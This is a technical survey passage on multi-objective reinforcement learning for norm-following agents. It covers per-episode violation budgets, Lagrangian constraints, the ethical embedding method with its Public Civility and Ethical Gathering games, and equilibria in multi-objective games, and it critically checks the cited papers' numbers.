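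The penalty weight (the Lagrange multiplier) can also lag behind the agent's behaviour. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) found that the weight oscillates and overshoots, which leads to violations during training. They reduced these problems by adjusting the weight according to the current excess over the limit and how fast that excess is changing, as well as the accumulated excess.

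### A budget for each episode

The fourth method follows the ESR criterion, which scores each episode before averaging. If R is the task return and v the number of violations, an agent with a budget of k violations gets the score

$$u(R, v) = \sigma\bigl(12\,(k + 0.5 - v)\bigr)\, R \;-\; v$$

The function σ is a smooth switch that is close to 1 while the agent is within its budget and close to 0 once it is over. With a budget of one violation and a task return of 35, the scores are:

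| Violations | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 35.0 | 33.9 | −1.9 | −3.0 |

The first violation lowers the return by about 1 point, and the second removes nearly all of it. A weighted sum cannot do this because it subtracts the same amount for every violation. The rule is a smoothed form of the thresholded lexicographic ordering in the previous section. Singh and colleagues also trained a strict version with a budget of zero and a penalty of 10 per violation.

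Instead of giving the agent this score once, at the end of the episode, Singh and colleagues reward each step with the change in the score so far:

$$r^u_t = u(R_t, v_t) - u(R_{t-1}, v_{t-1})$$

Here $R_t$ and $v_t$ are the running totals after step t. Suppose an agent has 20 points and one kill, for a score of 18.95. A second kill that brings in 2.5 points lowers the score to −1.94, so the reward for that step is about −20.9. When the rewards are added up over the episode, the intermediate scores cancel and only the final one remains. Kim, Suh and colleagues (2026) prove in *AETDICE* that this conversion turns an ESR objective into ordinary reinforcement learning with a single reward.

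The sum is exact only without discounting. Singh and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99 in their main runs and repeated some with a factor of 1. Discounting lowered the return by about 3 points in No Killing but improved the results in Sustainability.

The agent must also observe its running totals, since the penalty for the same cow can be 1 point or 20 depending on what the agent has already done. The learner therefore receives the multi-objective rule as a memory of those totals and a single reward that combines task and norm at every training step. Skalse and Abate's theorem does not rule this out, because it applies to a fixed set of states and the memory enlarges that set.

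Vamplew and Foale (2026) point out in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* that an agent with this memory still needs its rewards after it has stopped learning, because it uses them to update its totals. A game can supply them automatically, but a fishing robot would need working equipment to measure its catch.

A learned model could estimate the missing rewards, but its estimates may leave out information the agent needs. In Vamplew and Foale's example, the first step gives a reward of (4, 0) or (0, 4) at random, the agent can choose the reward it lacks in the second step, and its score is the lower of its two totals. An agent that sees its rewards always scores 4. An agent that relies on a model of the average first reward gets an estimate of (2, 2) every time, so it chooses wrongly half the time and scores 2 on average. It would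 then do better on a different route with a certain reward of (3, 3). Vamplew and Foale therefore recommend training the agent with the same model it will use after deployment.

### Similar averages, different worst episodes

Singh and colleagues did 183 training runs, including controls, with three random seeds per setting and a billion game steps per run. All agents had the same network and learning settings. They then tested every agent in the same environment, with no moral reward and no early endings, over about 2,400 episodes per setting. They counted every violation, whereas the game's achievement records would have shown only the first kill of each type of creature.

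Agents trained without a moral reward scored 37 points on average. They killed a harmless creature in 95 per cent of No Killing episodes and exceeded the wood limit by about 5 units per episode in Sustainability. Penalties, a heavy moral weight and the strict per-episode rule each reduced violations almost to zero and lowered the return by about 16 per cent.

All four methods lay on the same frontier of average return against average violations. This was expected because weighted sums can reach that whole frontier when agents may randomize their actions. The methods could differ only in how their violations were spread across episodes.

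Singh and colleagues looked for such differences among agents with similar returns in No Killing. The worst-decile mean is the average number of violations in the worst tenth of episodes.

| | Per-episode budget of 1 (ESR) | Average limit of 0.5 (Lagrangian) | Weight sweep, moral weight 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average return | 34.2 | 34.3 | 35.3 |
| Violations per 1,000 steps | 1.7 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
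| Episodes with more than one violation | 0.4% | 1.3% | 13.8% |
| Worst-decile mean | 1.04 | 1.14 | 2.20 |

The comparison with the weight sweep is uneven because the weighted-sum agent had a higher return than the ESR agent and violated the norm nearly twice as often. Singh and colleagues say this mismatch favors the weighted sum, but it probably makes the weighted sum's worst episodes look worse, since a higher return comes with more violations on a shared frontier. The two agents also lost almost the same amount for a first kill. A weight of 0.1 on a penalty of 10 is 1 point, which is also what the ESR agent loses within its budget, so the main difference between their objectives is the cap.

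The comparison with the Lagrangian agent is fairer, since the two agents have nearly the same averages. The ESR agent had more than one violation in about 10 of 2,400 episodes, and the Lagrangian agent in about 31. The difference in their worst-decile means was statistically significant but small, and the Lagrangian agent was never required to stay within one violation in each episode. The paper's two tables give different figures for how often the ESR agent killed anything (48 and 56 per cent of episodes), so they don't show which agent had more episodes without a kill.

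To check whether observing the running totals explained the result, Singh and colleagues also gave them to agents trained on a weighted sum. One such agent, with a return of 32.5, had a worst-decile mean of 1.12, close to the 1.18 of an ordinary weighted-sum agent with a return of 32.9. The running totals alone therefore did little, and the per-episode objective is the likelier cause. The control would be stronger if its return matched the ESR agent's 34.2.

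As the budget rose from one kill to two and then four, the worst-decile mean rose from 1.04 to 1.50 and 2.10, but the return fell from 34.2 to 34.0 and 33.2. Singh and colleagues conclude that most of the temptation lies in the first kill. However, the weighted-sum agent, with the same penalty per kill, had a return of 35.3 and made three or more kills in only 1.7 per cent of episodes, so an agent with a budget of four could have copied its behaviour. The shortfall more likely comes from training. Early on, an agent that often exceeds its budget keeps losing its whole score, and it may learn to avoid creatures altogether.

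### Evidence from the other tasks

The gap looks larger in Sustainability. At a return of about 34.5, the worst-decile mean was 1.14 for the ESR agent and 3.73 for the Lagrangian agent. The ESR agent had more than one violation in 10 per cent of episodes, and the Lagrangian agent in 55 per cent. But at least two violations in 55 per cent of episodes means an average of at least 1.1 per episode. Singh and colleagues used average limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4, so the Lagrangian agent either exceeded its limit or was allowed an average of at least two violations per episode.

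The ESR figures are also hard to reconcile. If 10 per cent of all episodes had two or more violations, the worst tenth should average at least 2. Both figures can be right only if they are averages over seeds that behaved very differently, and one Sustainability seed did collapse. The agent also had little reason to use its budget, because an extra unit of wood gained it about 1.1 points and lost it 1.

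Proportional Force could not test the limits, because even the unconstrained agents committed only 1.4 violations per 100,000 steps. It did show a risk of learning the trade-off from examples. Singh and colleagues trained a network to imitate their rule from ranked pairs of episodes. None of the Proportional Force examples contained more than one violation, and at high returns the network scored episodes with three violations above episodes with one. Agents trained with this network lost about 1.5 points of return without becoming safer.

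Tetteh and Fleming's experiments suggest that limiting harm in the worst episodes can be much harder than it was in No Killing. They trained agents with five standard methods on three robot-navigation tasks, and average harm in the worst tenth of episodes was 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget. Most of the agents also exceeded the budget on average across all episodes, so that average was enough to detect the problem. But one method averaged 19 on one task, within the budget of 25, while its worst tenth of episodes averaged 139.

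One remedy that Tetteh and Fleming tested is *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022), in which the agent observes how much of its budget is left and receives a penalty instead of the task reward once the budget is used up. Sootla and colleagues also showed that one policy can serve several budgets if the starting budget varies during training. In Tetteh and Fleming's navigation tests, the method's return collapsed before its worst episodes came within the limit. Singh and colleagues leave a comparison with Sauté RL to future work.

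In simulated running and walking, by contrast, several methods, including ordinary Lagrangian agents with a stricter average limit, kept the worst decile within the budget and still earned a high return. Tetteh and Fleming saw this only where agents could reliably produce safe, rewarding episodes. No Killing probably meets that condition because the agent can farm, which may be why a per-episode budget reduced the return so little there.

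### When an average is the right target

An average limit is appropriate when good episodes can offset bad ones. Singh and colleagues mention power and bandwidth budgets, where only long-run use matters and a cap on every episode would be needlessly strict. An average limit is not appropriate for killing cows, because sparing a cow in one episode does not offset killing one in another.

Preventing some harms requires several limits at once. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) describes workers who handle toxic substances. A high dose in one day, a large total over a month and a moderate average over years can each injure them, so a work schedule must limit all three.

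Averages are also misleading when a loss is permanent. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) describes a delivery robot that can take a fast route, which earns an average of about 89 points per trip, or a safe route, which earns 80. Each trip on the fast route carries a 1 per cent chance of destroying the robot, so a robot that always takes it has only a 37 per cent chance of surviving 100 trips.

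A limit in every episode can also fail if damage carries over from one episode to the next. Suppose the fishers at the 100-ton lake treat each month as an episode and allow themselves 2 tons above the sustainable total of 50. They keep to this limit, but the stock at the start of each month falls from 100 tons to 96, 88, 72 and 40, and in the fifth month they empty the lake. A limit on the fish left in the water would prevent this, as would a score covering several years.

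If the resource is divided into parts, the limit may have to apply to each part. For example, in the version of Harvest that McKee and colleagues used, the average across the orchard can be healthy even when the agents have permanently stripped some patches.

Singh and colleagues' wood limit does not test any of this, because it is a fixed quota for one agent. No other agent can take the wood it leaves, so there is no shared-resource dilemma. *Multi-Agent Craftax* (Al Omari, Matthews and colleagues, 2025) presents versions of the game in which researchers could test such a dilemma. Several agents share a world and, in one version, trade with one another.

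## Calculating the weight of the moral reward

The Lagrangian method sets the penalty for a violation during training and raises it whenever the agent exceeds its limit. Ethical embedding instead calculates the weight of the moral reward before training starts. The designer models the environment with task and norm as separate objectives, works out how much task reward an agent could gain by misbehaving, and makes the weight large enough that misbehaving never increases the agent's total reward. The designer then combines the two rewards into one, and the agent learns a single policy for deployment using an ordinary algorithm such as Q-learning.

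Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues point out that earlier designers, such as Wu and Lin, tuned the weight by hand and had no guarantee that it was large enough. Ethical embedding is meant to provide that guarantee, first for one agent and then for several.

### Penalties and praise

To build the moral reward, Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022), in *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*, start from a distinction in moral philosophy between what people must do and what it would be good to do. Charity, for example, is good without being obligatory, so a list of duties and prohibitions leaves it out. Their moral reward therefore has two parts:

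$$r_{\text{moral}} = r_N + r_E$$

The penalty part, $r_N$, is −1 for each norm the agent violates, by doing something forbidden or failing to do something obligatory. The praise part, $r_E$, is a positive number up to 1 for acts the designer considers praiseworthy. Everything else scores 0, including acts that are bad but permitted.

A policy is ethical if it never incurs a penalty and no other policy earns more praise. An ethical-optimal policy has the highest task return among the ethical ones. The ordering is lexicographic, with the moral objective ranked first. The goal of ethical embedding is to find a weight for the moral reward at which every policy that is optimal for the merged reward is also ethical-optimal.

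The definition only works if an ethical policy exists. Suppose an agent can rescue two people, for 1 point of praise each, but only by breaking a norm, which carries a penalty of 1. The policy with the most praise then incurs a penalty, so no policy is ethical, and the sum of praise and penalty is higher by 2 − 1 = 1 if the agent breaks the norm. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues exclude such genuine moral dilemmas by assumption, appealing to the principle that "ought implies can".

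### One agent and a piece of garbage

The calculation for one agent has three steps:

1. Compute the convex hull for a task weight of 1 and every positive moral weight w. Each policy on it comes with a task return and a moral return.
2. Pick the policy with the highest moral return and the runner-up.
3. Find the weight at which the two tie, and set w slightly above it.

If the best policy has returns $(V_{\text{task}}, V_{\text{moral}})$ and the runner-up has $(V'_{\text{task}}, V'_{\text{moral}})$, they tie at

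$$w = \frac{V'_{\text{task}} - V_{\text{task}}}{V_{\text{moral}} - V'_{\text{moral}}}$$

The threshold for the weight w is the task return that the agent gives up for each extra point of moral return when it switches from the runner-up to the most moral policy. The runner-up is the policy on the convex hull with the second-highest moral return. The designer can ignore the other policies because, as w rises, the optimum moves along the hull in order of moral return, so the runner-up is the last optimum before the most moral policy. If the agent can start in several states, the weight has to be large enough for all of them.

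Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues illustrate this with the Public Civility Game. An agent on its way to work, with another agent walking beside it, finds garbage blocking its path. It can push the garbage aside, which may hit the other agent, or take it to a bin, which is slower. The task reward is 20 for arriving and −1 for every other step. The moral reward is −1 for hitting the other agent and 1 for using the bin. The only randomness is at the first step, when the other agent has a 50 per cent chance of standing still.

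Three policies lie on the convex hull:

| Policy | Task return | Moral return | Optimal when w is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unethical: ignores the other agent | 4.67 | −0.5 | Below 5.2 |
| Regimented: never hits the other agent | 1.43 | 0.12 | Between 5.2 and 7 |
| Ethical: always uses the bin | 0.59 | 0.24 | Above 7 |

The last threshold is (1.43 − 0.59)/(0.24 − 0.12) = 7. At a discount factor of 0.7, these returns correspond to arriving on the fourth step under the unethical policy and on the sixth under the ethical one. The regimented agent arrives on the fifth or the sixth with equal probability, which suggests that it pushes the garbage aside when that is safe and uses the bin when it is not. A designer who only wanted to prevent injuries could therefore stop at a weight just above 5.2, because the increase from there to above 7 is needed only to make the agent perform the praiseworthy act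 as well.

The threshold weight depends on the scale of the moral rewards. In an earlier version of the game, the penalty and bonus were 10 instead of 1, and the threshold was 0.7 instead of 7. At the threshold, the weighted penalty or bonus is 7 points in both versions. The 2022 paper gives its rewards as 1 but reports training the agent at a weight of 0.71, apparently left over from the earlier version. With rewards of 1, that weight would give the unethical policy a score of about 4.3 and the ethical one about 0.8, so the agent would learn to throw the garbage.

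Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues look for the smallest sufficient weight because they want to change the agent's original environment as little as possible. The drawback is that, at a weight of 7.1, the ethical policy scores only half a per cent more than the regimented one (2.294 against 2.282). Their table-based Q-learner, working in a tiny world, could detect this difference and settled on the ethical policy in fewer than 1,500 episodes, but an agent with noisier estimates might not detect it. A weight of 10 would widen the gap, with scores of 2.99 and 2.63.

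### Why a large enough weight exists

*Guaranteeing the Learning of Ethical Behaviour through Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar) gives the clearest proof. Any unethical policy has a lower moral return than an ethical policy, by some amount d > 0, but its task return may be higher by some amount D. The unethical policy therefore scores lower than the ethical one whenever the weight w exceeds D/d.

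An environment with finitely many states and actions has finitely many deterministic policies, meaning policies that always choose the same action in a given state. One of the unethical ones therefore has the largest ratio D/d, and any weight above that ratio rules out all of them. The remaining ethical policies all have the same moral return, so the best of them is the one with the highest task return, which is the ethical-optimal policy. Policies that act at random need no separate treatment, because a single reward always has a deterministic optimal policy.

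The proof would fail if an agent could misbehave by arbitrarily small amounts. Suppose a fisher can exceed a quota by any amount, and an excess of x tons adds √x to its task return and subtracts x from its moral return. Deterring that excess takes a weight above √x/x = 1/√x. The weight must be above 10 for an excess of 0.01 tons and above 100 for an excess of 0.0001 tons, so no finite weight deters every excess. If the fisher can only catch whole kilograms, the smallest excess is 0.001 tons and a weight of 32 is enough.

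This is consistent with Skalse and Abate's theorem, because a large weight only puts the right policy first and can leave others out of lexicographic order. In the Public Civility Game, an agent that follows the ethical policy in 90 per cent of episodes and the unethical one in the rest has a moral return of 0.9 × 0.24 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.166. The regimented agent's moral return is 0.12, so a lexicographic ordering ranks the mixed agent higher. At a weight of 7.1, however, the merged reward ranks the mixed agent lower, with a score of 2.18 against 2.28. A larger weight would correct this pair, but other mixtures have a moral return only slightly above 0.12 and a lower task return than the regimented agent, and some of them would still be in the wrong order at any finite weight.

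For an agent that stops short of the optimum, the proof therefore says nothing about which imperfect policy it ends up with.

### Several agents

With several agents, one agent's returns depend on what the others do, so the weight needed to make it act ethically might depend on them too. In the multi-agent version, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring each agent to have a policy that, whatever the others do, maximises its moral return and has the highest task return among its ethical policies. Game theorists call such a policy dominant. If every agent has one, some finite weight makes it dominant under the merged reward too, and each agent can learn it without modelling the others.

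The designer first computes the target, the joint policy that the agents should learn, and then the weight:

1. Fix the other agents' policies arbitrarily. In the experiment below, the other agent simply stood still.
2. Compute each agent's ethical-optimal policy by planning with the moral objective ranked first. Together, these policies form the target.
3. For each agent, fix the others at their target policies and calculate a weight as in the case of one agent.
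4. Give every agent the largest of these weights.

The arbitrary choice in the first step doesn't affect the result because an agent's dominant policy is the same whatever the other agents do. The largest weight works for every agent because any weight above an agent's own threshold is enough. Each agent could have its own weight, but Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues consider it unfair to reward some agents more than others for the same good conduct.

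The third step tests each agent only against others who already behave ethically, so the weight it finds makes the target a Nash equilibrium. For the target to be dominant as well, ethical behaviour must be hardest to motivate when everyone else already behaves ethically. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues have in mind situations where a few volunteers are enough, such as when several people walk past a child drowning in a shallow pond. They also mention Cleanup, though they did not test it.

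The games in the first section show when this condition holds. Suppose the moral reward is 1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, defecting against a cooperator yields 5 instead of 4, so the calculation gives a weight of 1. Cooperating against a defector already yields more than defecting, so any weight above 1 makes cooperation dominant. In the Stag Hunt, cooperating with a cooperator already yields 5 instead of 4, so the calculation allows any positive weight. But against a defector, cooperating yields 1 and defecting yields 2. At a weight of 0.1, mutual defection would still be an equilibrium for two agents that distrust each other. A weight above 1 would solve this, but the procedure would not identify that threshold. The calculation is therefore reliable when agents defect out of greed, but it can set the weight too low when they defect out of fear.

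The basic requirement of dominance also limits which norms the method can handle. The method suits moral rewards for an agent's own conduct, like the kindness reward, but not the equality reward of Tennant and colleagues, because the best reply under that reward depends on the other player's move.

### The Ethical Gathering Game

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues tested the procedure on two agents in a grid of 12 cells, three of which grow apples. An empty apple cell has a 5 per cent chance of regrowing its apple at each step unless an agent is standing on it. Each agent needs 10 apples to survive. One agent is more efficient than the other and gets the apple whenever both reach it at the same time. The agents can also put apples into a shared donation box or take them out.

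Apples always grow back here, so the agents cannot destroy the resource as they can in Harvest. The problem is that the efficient agent can take most of the apples, even though about 40 grow in a run of 400 steps, twice what the two agents need.

| Signal | When the agent receives it | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward | Gathering an apple | 1 |
| Task reward | Each step with fewer than 10 apples | −1 |
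| Task reward | Donating an apple | −1 |
| Moral reward (penalty) | Trying to take from the box with 10 or more apples | −1 |
| Moral reward (praise) | Donating with more than 10 apples, if the box has room | 0.7 |

To show that donating is dominant, the researchers tabulate the immediate rewards in a state where both agents have surplus apples, the box is partly full and no apples are nearby. Whatever the other agent does, donating gives a reward of 0.7w − 1, taking from the box gives −w and any other action gives 0. Donating is therefore better than doing nothing when w exceeds 1/0.7, or about 1.43.

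The calculated weights are higher. For a box that holds five apples, the efficient agent needs a weight of 1.6 and the other agent needs 2.6, so both trained with 2.6. The two agents have the same immediate payoffs, so the difference in weights must come from later rewards.

One such effect is that donating takes up a step the agent could have spent gathering. Suppose an agent with a surplus apple is next to another apple. At the study's discount factor of 0.8, its options are worth:

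$$\text{donate, then gather: } (0.7w - 1) + 0.8 \qquad \text{gather, then donate: } 1 + 0.8\,(0.7w - 1)$$

Donating at once is better only if 0.7w − 1 exceeds 1, so the weight w must be above 2.86. This threshold is twice that of the tabulated state, although the rewards are the same. A designer who checked only one state could easily set the weight too low, so the procedure compares the returns of whole policies.

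By this arithmetic, even a weight of 2.6 is slightly too low. The target policy donates any surplus immediately, but an agent trained at 2.6 should gather the nearby apple first. The delay is harmless, but it departs from the strict ranking that the method is supposed to guarantee. The weight may be too low because the procedure compares policies from the starting state. In the plotted runs, the first donation comes at about step 100 or later. By then, a discount factor of 0.8 has shrunk any reward to less than a billionth of its value, so the order of two donations barely affects the comparison.

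The researchers also simplified the agents' observations. An agent observes only whether it has no apples, one to nine, exactly 10 or more than 10. This cuts the number of states from more than 5 million to 18,432. The weights they calculated therefore apply to this simplified model.

### A loophole in the praise

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove that multiplying the penalties or the praise by a positive number leaves the target unchanged, because the procedure adjusts the weight to compensate. They conclude that a praise reward of 2.34 would lead to the same behaviour as one of 0.7.

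The rules of the game appear to let an agent that already has 10 apples take one from the box, for a penalty of 1, and put it back at the next step for praise. This round trip loses moral reward if the praise is 0.7, but if the praise is 2.34, the second step is worth 0.8 × 2.34 = 1.87, so each round trip gains 0.87. Any praise above 1.25 would produce a gain, and a larger moral weight would make the round trip more attractive.

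The theorem doesn't rule this out because it assumes that one policy can both incur the fewest penalties and earn the most praise. In this game, an agent earns the most praise by repeatedly taking apples it doesn't need so that it can donate them again. Strictly, the game doesn't meet the theorem's condition at 0.7 either. The calculation works at 0.7 because it uses the sum of penalties and praise, which is higher there if the agent leaves the box alone. A designer who adds praise to a moral reward should check whether an agent can earn it by creating a need and then meeting it.

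### What the agents learned

The researchers trained two independent Q-learners for 60,000 episodes in each environment, then ran the learned policies 50 times for 400 steps. They tried boxes that hold 1, 5 and 15 apples, with calculated weights of 2.2, 2.6 and 1.9 respectively. For comparison, they also trained two agents on the task reward alone.

| Environment | Less efficient agent's apples | Efficient agent's apples | Apples in the box | Runs in which both survive | Gini ratio |
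|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No moral reward | 8.5 | 34.5 | 0 | 40% | 0.6 |
| Box holds 1 | 15.5 | 27.5 | 1.0 | 100% | 0.28 |
| Box holds 5 | 15.1 | 21.4 | 5.0 | 100% | 0.18 |
| Box holds 15 | 12.4 | 14.6 | 14.9 | 100% | 0.08 |

With the moral reward, both agents survived in every run. The efficient agent gathered enough apples for itself and then began to donate, while the less efficient agent took apples from the box until it had enough. In a plotted run with the largest box, the less efficient agent also donated once it had a surplus.

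This version of the Gini ratio ranges from 0 to 1 even with two agents, where it is twice the standard index. The four environments score about 0.70, 0.86, 0.91 and 0.96 on the equality measure from the first section.

The largest box reduces inequality but leaves both agents with fewer apples than the smallest, which holds one apple. The less efficient agent has 12.4 apples instead of 15.5, and the efficient one has 14.6 instead of 27.5. Together they hold 27 apples instead of 43, mostly because the largest box is still full when the run ends; they gather almost as many apples in both cases. A designer who judged by the Gini ratio would choose the largest box, while one who judged by the worst-off agent, as the maximin rule does, would choose the smallest.

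The agents fill the box because they receive the moral reward for donating whenever the box has room, whether or not anyone needs the apples. Ethical embedding ensured that the agents pursued the norm as written. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot determine whether a moral reward is well specified, and they recommend that an ethics expert oversee any real application.

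### Agents that rank the objectives themselves

If the target is a lexicographic ordering, the agents could also learn it directly with lexicographic Q-learning, which keeps task and norm separate throughout training. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues tried this with the five-apple box. When the agents ranked the moral objective first, both agents survived and the box filled up, but the efficient agent ended with about 5 apples fewer than under the merged reward. When they ranked the task first, neither used the box and only the efficient agent survived.

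The researchers attribute the missing apples to lexicographic Q-learning being a single-agent algorithm, with no guarantee of reaching an equilibrium among several agents. This explanation is hard to reconcile with their own theory. If each agent has a policy that is best whatever the other does, a single-agent algorithm should find it. Their merged-reward agents also used a single-agent algorithm, ordinary Q-learning, and did well.

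Noise may be a better explanation. Estimates learned from experience rarely tie exactly, so in a lexicographic learner, small errors in the moral estimates can decide choices that the task reward should have decided. A merged reward avoids this problem because the task reward always has some weight. Dominance may also not quite hold in the game. Gathering as many apples as possible may be the best plan whatever the other agent does, but the best apple to walk towards depends on where the other agent is going.

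The agents failed when the task came first because they were told to put it first, so the failure is weak evidence about MORL. The same designer could have made the merged reward fail by giving the norm a weight of zero.

The comparison is also too small to favour either design in general. It covers two agents, one small grid, one box size and one MORL algorithm, apparently with a single training run for each setting. Both designs depend on a lexicographic calculation. The procedure finds its target policy by planning with the moral objective ranked first, so the experiment compares two ways of getting agents to a policy that a multi-objective algorithm had already found. Calculating the weight took about an hour for each environment, and training took about 24 hours.

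A designer with a complete model of the environment could install the target policy directly in agents they control, but Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues rely on training because the designer may not control the agents. They assume that other people build the agents and choose the learning algorithms, so the designer can only shape the incentives. *Reinforcement Learning for Value Alignment* (Rodríguez Soto, 2023) calls this the environment-designer approach, in contrast to an agent-centric approach, which relies on each agent to apply the right algorithm.

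The argument is strongest when the moral reward is something that outside agents already want, such as money. A regulator that fines overfishing doesn't need to know how each fleet plans its trips. The argument is weaker when the moral reward is only a number in a training program, because whoever builds an agent can leave that number out as easily as they can rank the task first. In both cases, the designer also has to know the agents' task rewards to calculate the weight. An agent that valued apples twice as much as the designer assumed would need twice the weight.

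### Conflicting duties, several values and larger environments

The assumption that an ethical policy exists is hardest to defend when duties conflict. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025) describes a robot that delivers packages across a narrow bridge. It must not push anyone off the bridge, and it must rescue people who fall into the water. Usually it can do both. If someone on the bridge blocks the way to a drowning person, it may have to choose, and then no policy avoids every violation. An agent trained on a merged reward would still choose, but its choice would depend on the sizes of the two penalties, and the guarantee would not cover it.

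Dargasz's own agent learns explicit rules that link facts to duties, such as "someone is in the water" to "rescue them", and an order of priority. It learns both from a judge's case-by-case corrections. Separate components then carry out the duties. Dargasz compared this agent with one trained by ethical embedding and regards the results as support for the explicit rules, but also reports limitations in the new design.

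Rodriguez-Soto and his co-authors have since extended the method to rankings of several values, first in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2023). According to Deschamps and colleagues, the designer starts from a system of values, and the algorithm calculates a set of weights that again yields a single reward. They note that the version for several agents, by contrast, handles only one task and one moral objective.

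*Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems*, a later journal article by Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, applies the method to an autonomous vehicle with three values: safety, comfort and achievement, which represents the vehicle's own task. The vehicle learned different behaviour depending on how the designer ranked the values. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues also measured how the amount of computation changes with the number of values.

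Longer rankings can also make learning harder, because each value needs enough weight to outweigh everything below it. If each step up the ranking required multiplying the weight by 7, as in the Public Civility Game, the top value in a ranking of five would have 7⁴ = 2,401 times the weight of the bottom one. Small errors in the agent's estimates of the top value could then outweigh the bottom value completely.

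In *Bridging the Gap between Value Alignment and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and Sabater-Mir (2025) propose using MORL to design the protocols of organisations whose values conflict and to train their members to respect those values.

Larger environments are a more immediate obstacle. Computing a convex hull with n policies takes on the order of n log n times as much work as planning for a single reward, which already requires a model of every state. Even a grid of 12 cells needed a simplified model. *An approximate process for designing ethical environments with multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Mayoral Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, 2024) introduced an approximate version for several agents, and *An approximate embedding for designing ethical reinforcement learning environments* (Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, 2025) developed it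 into the Approximate Ethical Embedding Process.

An approximate weight needs a wider safety margin than an exact one. In the Public Civility Game, the exact threshold is 7. If the estimate were 5 per cent too low (6.65), the agent would learn the regimented policy, and if it were 30 per cent too low (4.9), the agent would learn to throw the garbage regardless of who was in the way.

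## Several agents with several objectives

Ethical embedding works for several agents only if each has a policy that is best whatever the others do. Most shared-resource games have no such policy, and each agent has to learn while the others are changing too. In these games, researchers use the reward vector in two ways. They can give it one entry for each value an agent cares about, such as its own gain, the group's gain and compliance with a norm, and study whether agents with different trade-offs can settle on stable behaviour. Or they can give it one entry for each agent that a decision affects, and study which distribution of gains and losses counts as best.

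### A game with no equilibrium

John Nash proved in 1951 that every finite game with a single payoff per player has at least one equilibrium if players may randomise. Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues (2020), in *A utility-based analysis of equilibria in multi-objective normal form games*, showed that this guarantee fails under SER when players apply non-linear rules to their average payoffs.

One of their games can be pictured as two agents managing a lake together. Each month, each agent either fishes, which adds 2 to the catch, or restocks, which adds 2 to the stock. Both agents receive the same vector of (catch, stock).

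| | Balancer fishes | Balancer restocks |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist fishes | (4, 0) | (2, 2) |
| Specialist restocks | (2, 2) | (0, 4) |

The agents differ only in their trade-off rules. The specialist scores an average vector (c, s) as c² + s², which is highest when everything goes into one objective. The balancer scores it as c × s, which is highest when c and s are equal.

Suppose the specialist fishes in a share x of months and the balancer in a share y. The average vector is then

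$$\bigl(2(x+y),\; 4 - 2(x+y)\bigr)$$

The balancer does best when x + y = 1, which it can always achieve by setting y = 1 − x. The specialist does best when x + y is as far from 1 as possible, so its best policy is always to fish or always to restock. If the specialist always fishes, the balancer always restocks. The specialist then does better by always restocking too, so the balancer switches to always fishing, and the cycle repeats. No two policies are best responses to each other, so the game has no Nash equilibrium.

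Nash's proof assumes that a player who is indifferent between two actions is also content to randomise between them, but this is not true of the specialist. Against a balancer that fishes half the time, the specialist scores 3² + 1² = 10 by always fishing or always restocking, but only 2² + 2² = 8 by doing each half the time.

Under ESR, each agent scores each month and then averages the scores. The specialist gets 16 and the balancer 0 when they do the same thing, and they get 8 and 4 when they do different things. These are ordinary payoffs, so Nash's theorem applies. In equilibrium, each agent fishes with probability one half, and the specialist averages 12 and the balancer 2.

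A weighted sum gives the same result whether it is applied before or after averaging, so agents trained by reward embedding also keep the guarantee. Röpke, Roijers and colleagues (2021) proved in *On Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games With Vectorial Payoffs* that an equilibrium also exists under SER if every agent's rule is continuous and quasiconcave. A rule is quasiconcave if a mixture of two outcomes never scores below the worse of them. The theorem covers the balancer's rule but not the specialist's. It also doesn't cover strict thresholds, such as the earlier requirement to leave a stock of at least 4, because the score jumps at the threshold.

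Agents may use different criteria. In an example from the same paper, a casual visitor and an athlete share a small gym. The visitor judges each workout separately (ESR), while the athlete wants cardio and strength to balance over many workouts (SER). Here an equilibrium does exist, in which the visitor always runs and the athlete runs half the time and lifts weights the other half.

### Learning without a stable target

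Rădulescu and colleagues ran pairs of learners on the specialist and balancer game 100 times, for 10,000 rounds each. Each agent learned the average payoff vector for each of its actions, then calculated the mix of actions that scored best under its own rule. Each agent therefore kept the objectives separate while learning and merged them when choosing what to do. The learners never converged, and more training would not have helped, because the game has no equilibrium.

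Researchers have proposed two ways to restore stability. In *Bridging the Gap Between Single and Multi Objective Games*, Röpke, Groenland and colleagues (2023) let players randomise over whole policies and proved that an equilibrium then exists whenever the trade-off rules are continuous. At the lake, the specialist would toss a coin once to decide whether to fish every month or restock every month, while the balancer fished in half the months. Their expected scores would be 10 and 3, and neither could gain by changing. However, a balancer that kept learning would soon detect the result of the toss and adjust, so this solution suits agents that commit to a policy in advance.

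The other proposal is a signal that recommends an action to each agent. Rădulescu and colleagues made all four combinations of actions equally likely and had each agent judge its average payoff given the recommendation it received. Neither agent could then gain by switching to the other action, and the learners ended up close to the recommended distribution of outcomes. But this test covers only switching to the other action, not randomising between the two. The balancer scores 3 if it follows its recommendation and would score 4 if it chose its action by tossing a coin. When the agents instead averaged their payoffs over all the signals they might receive, they abandoned the recommendations.

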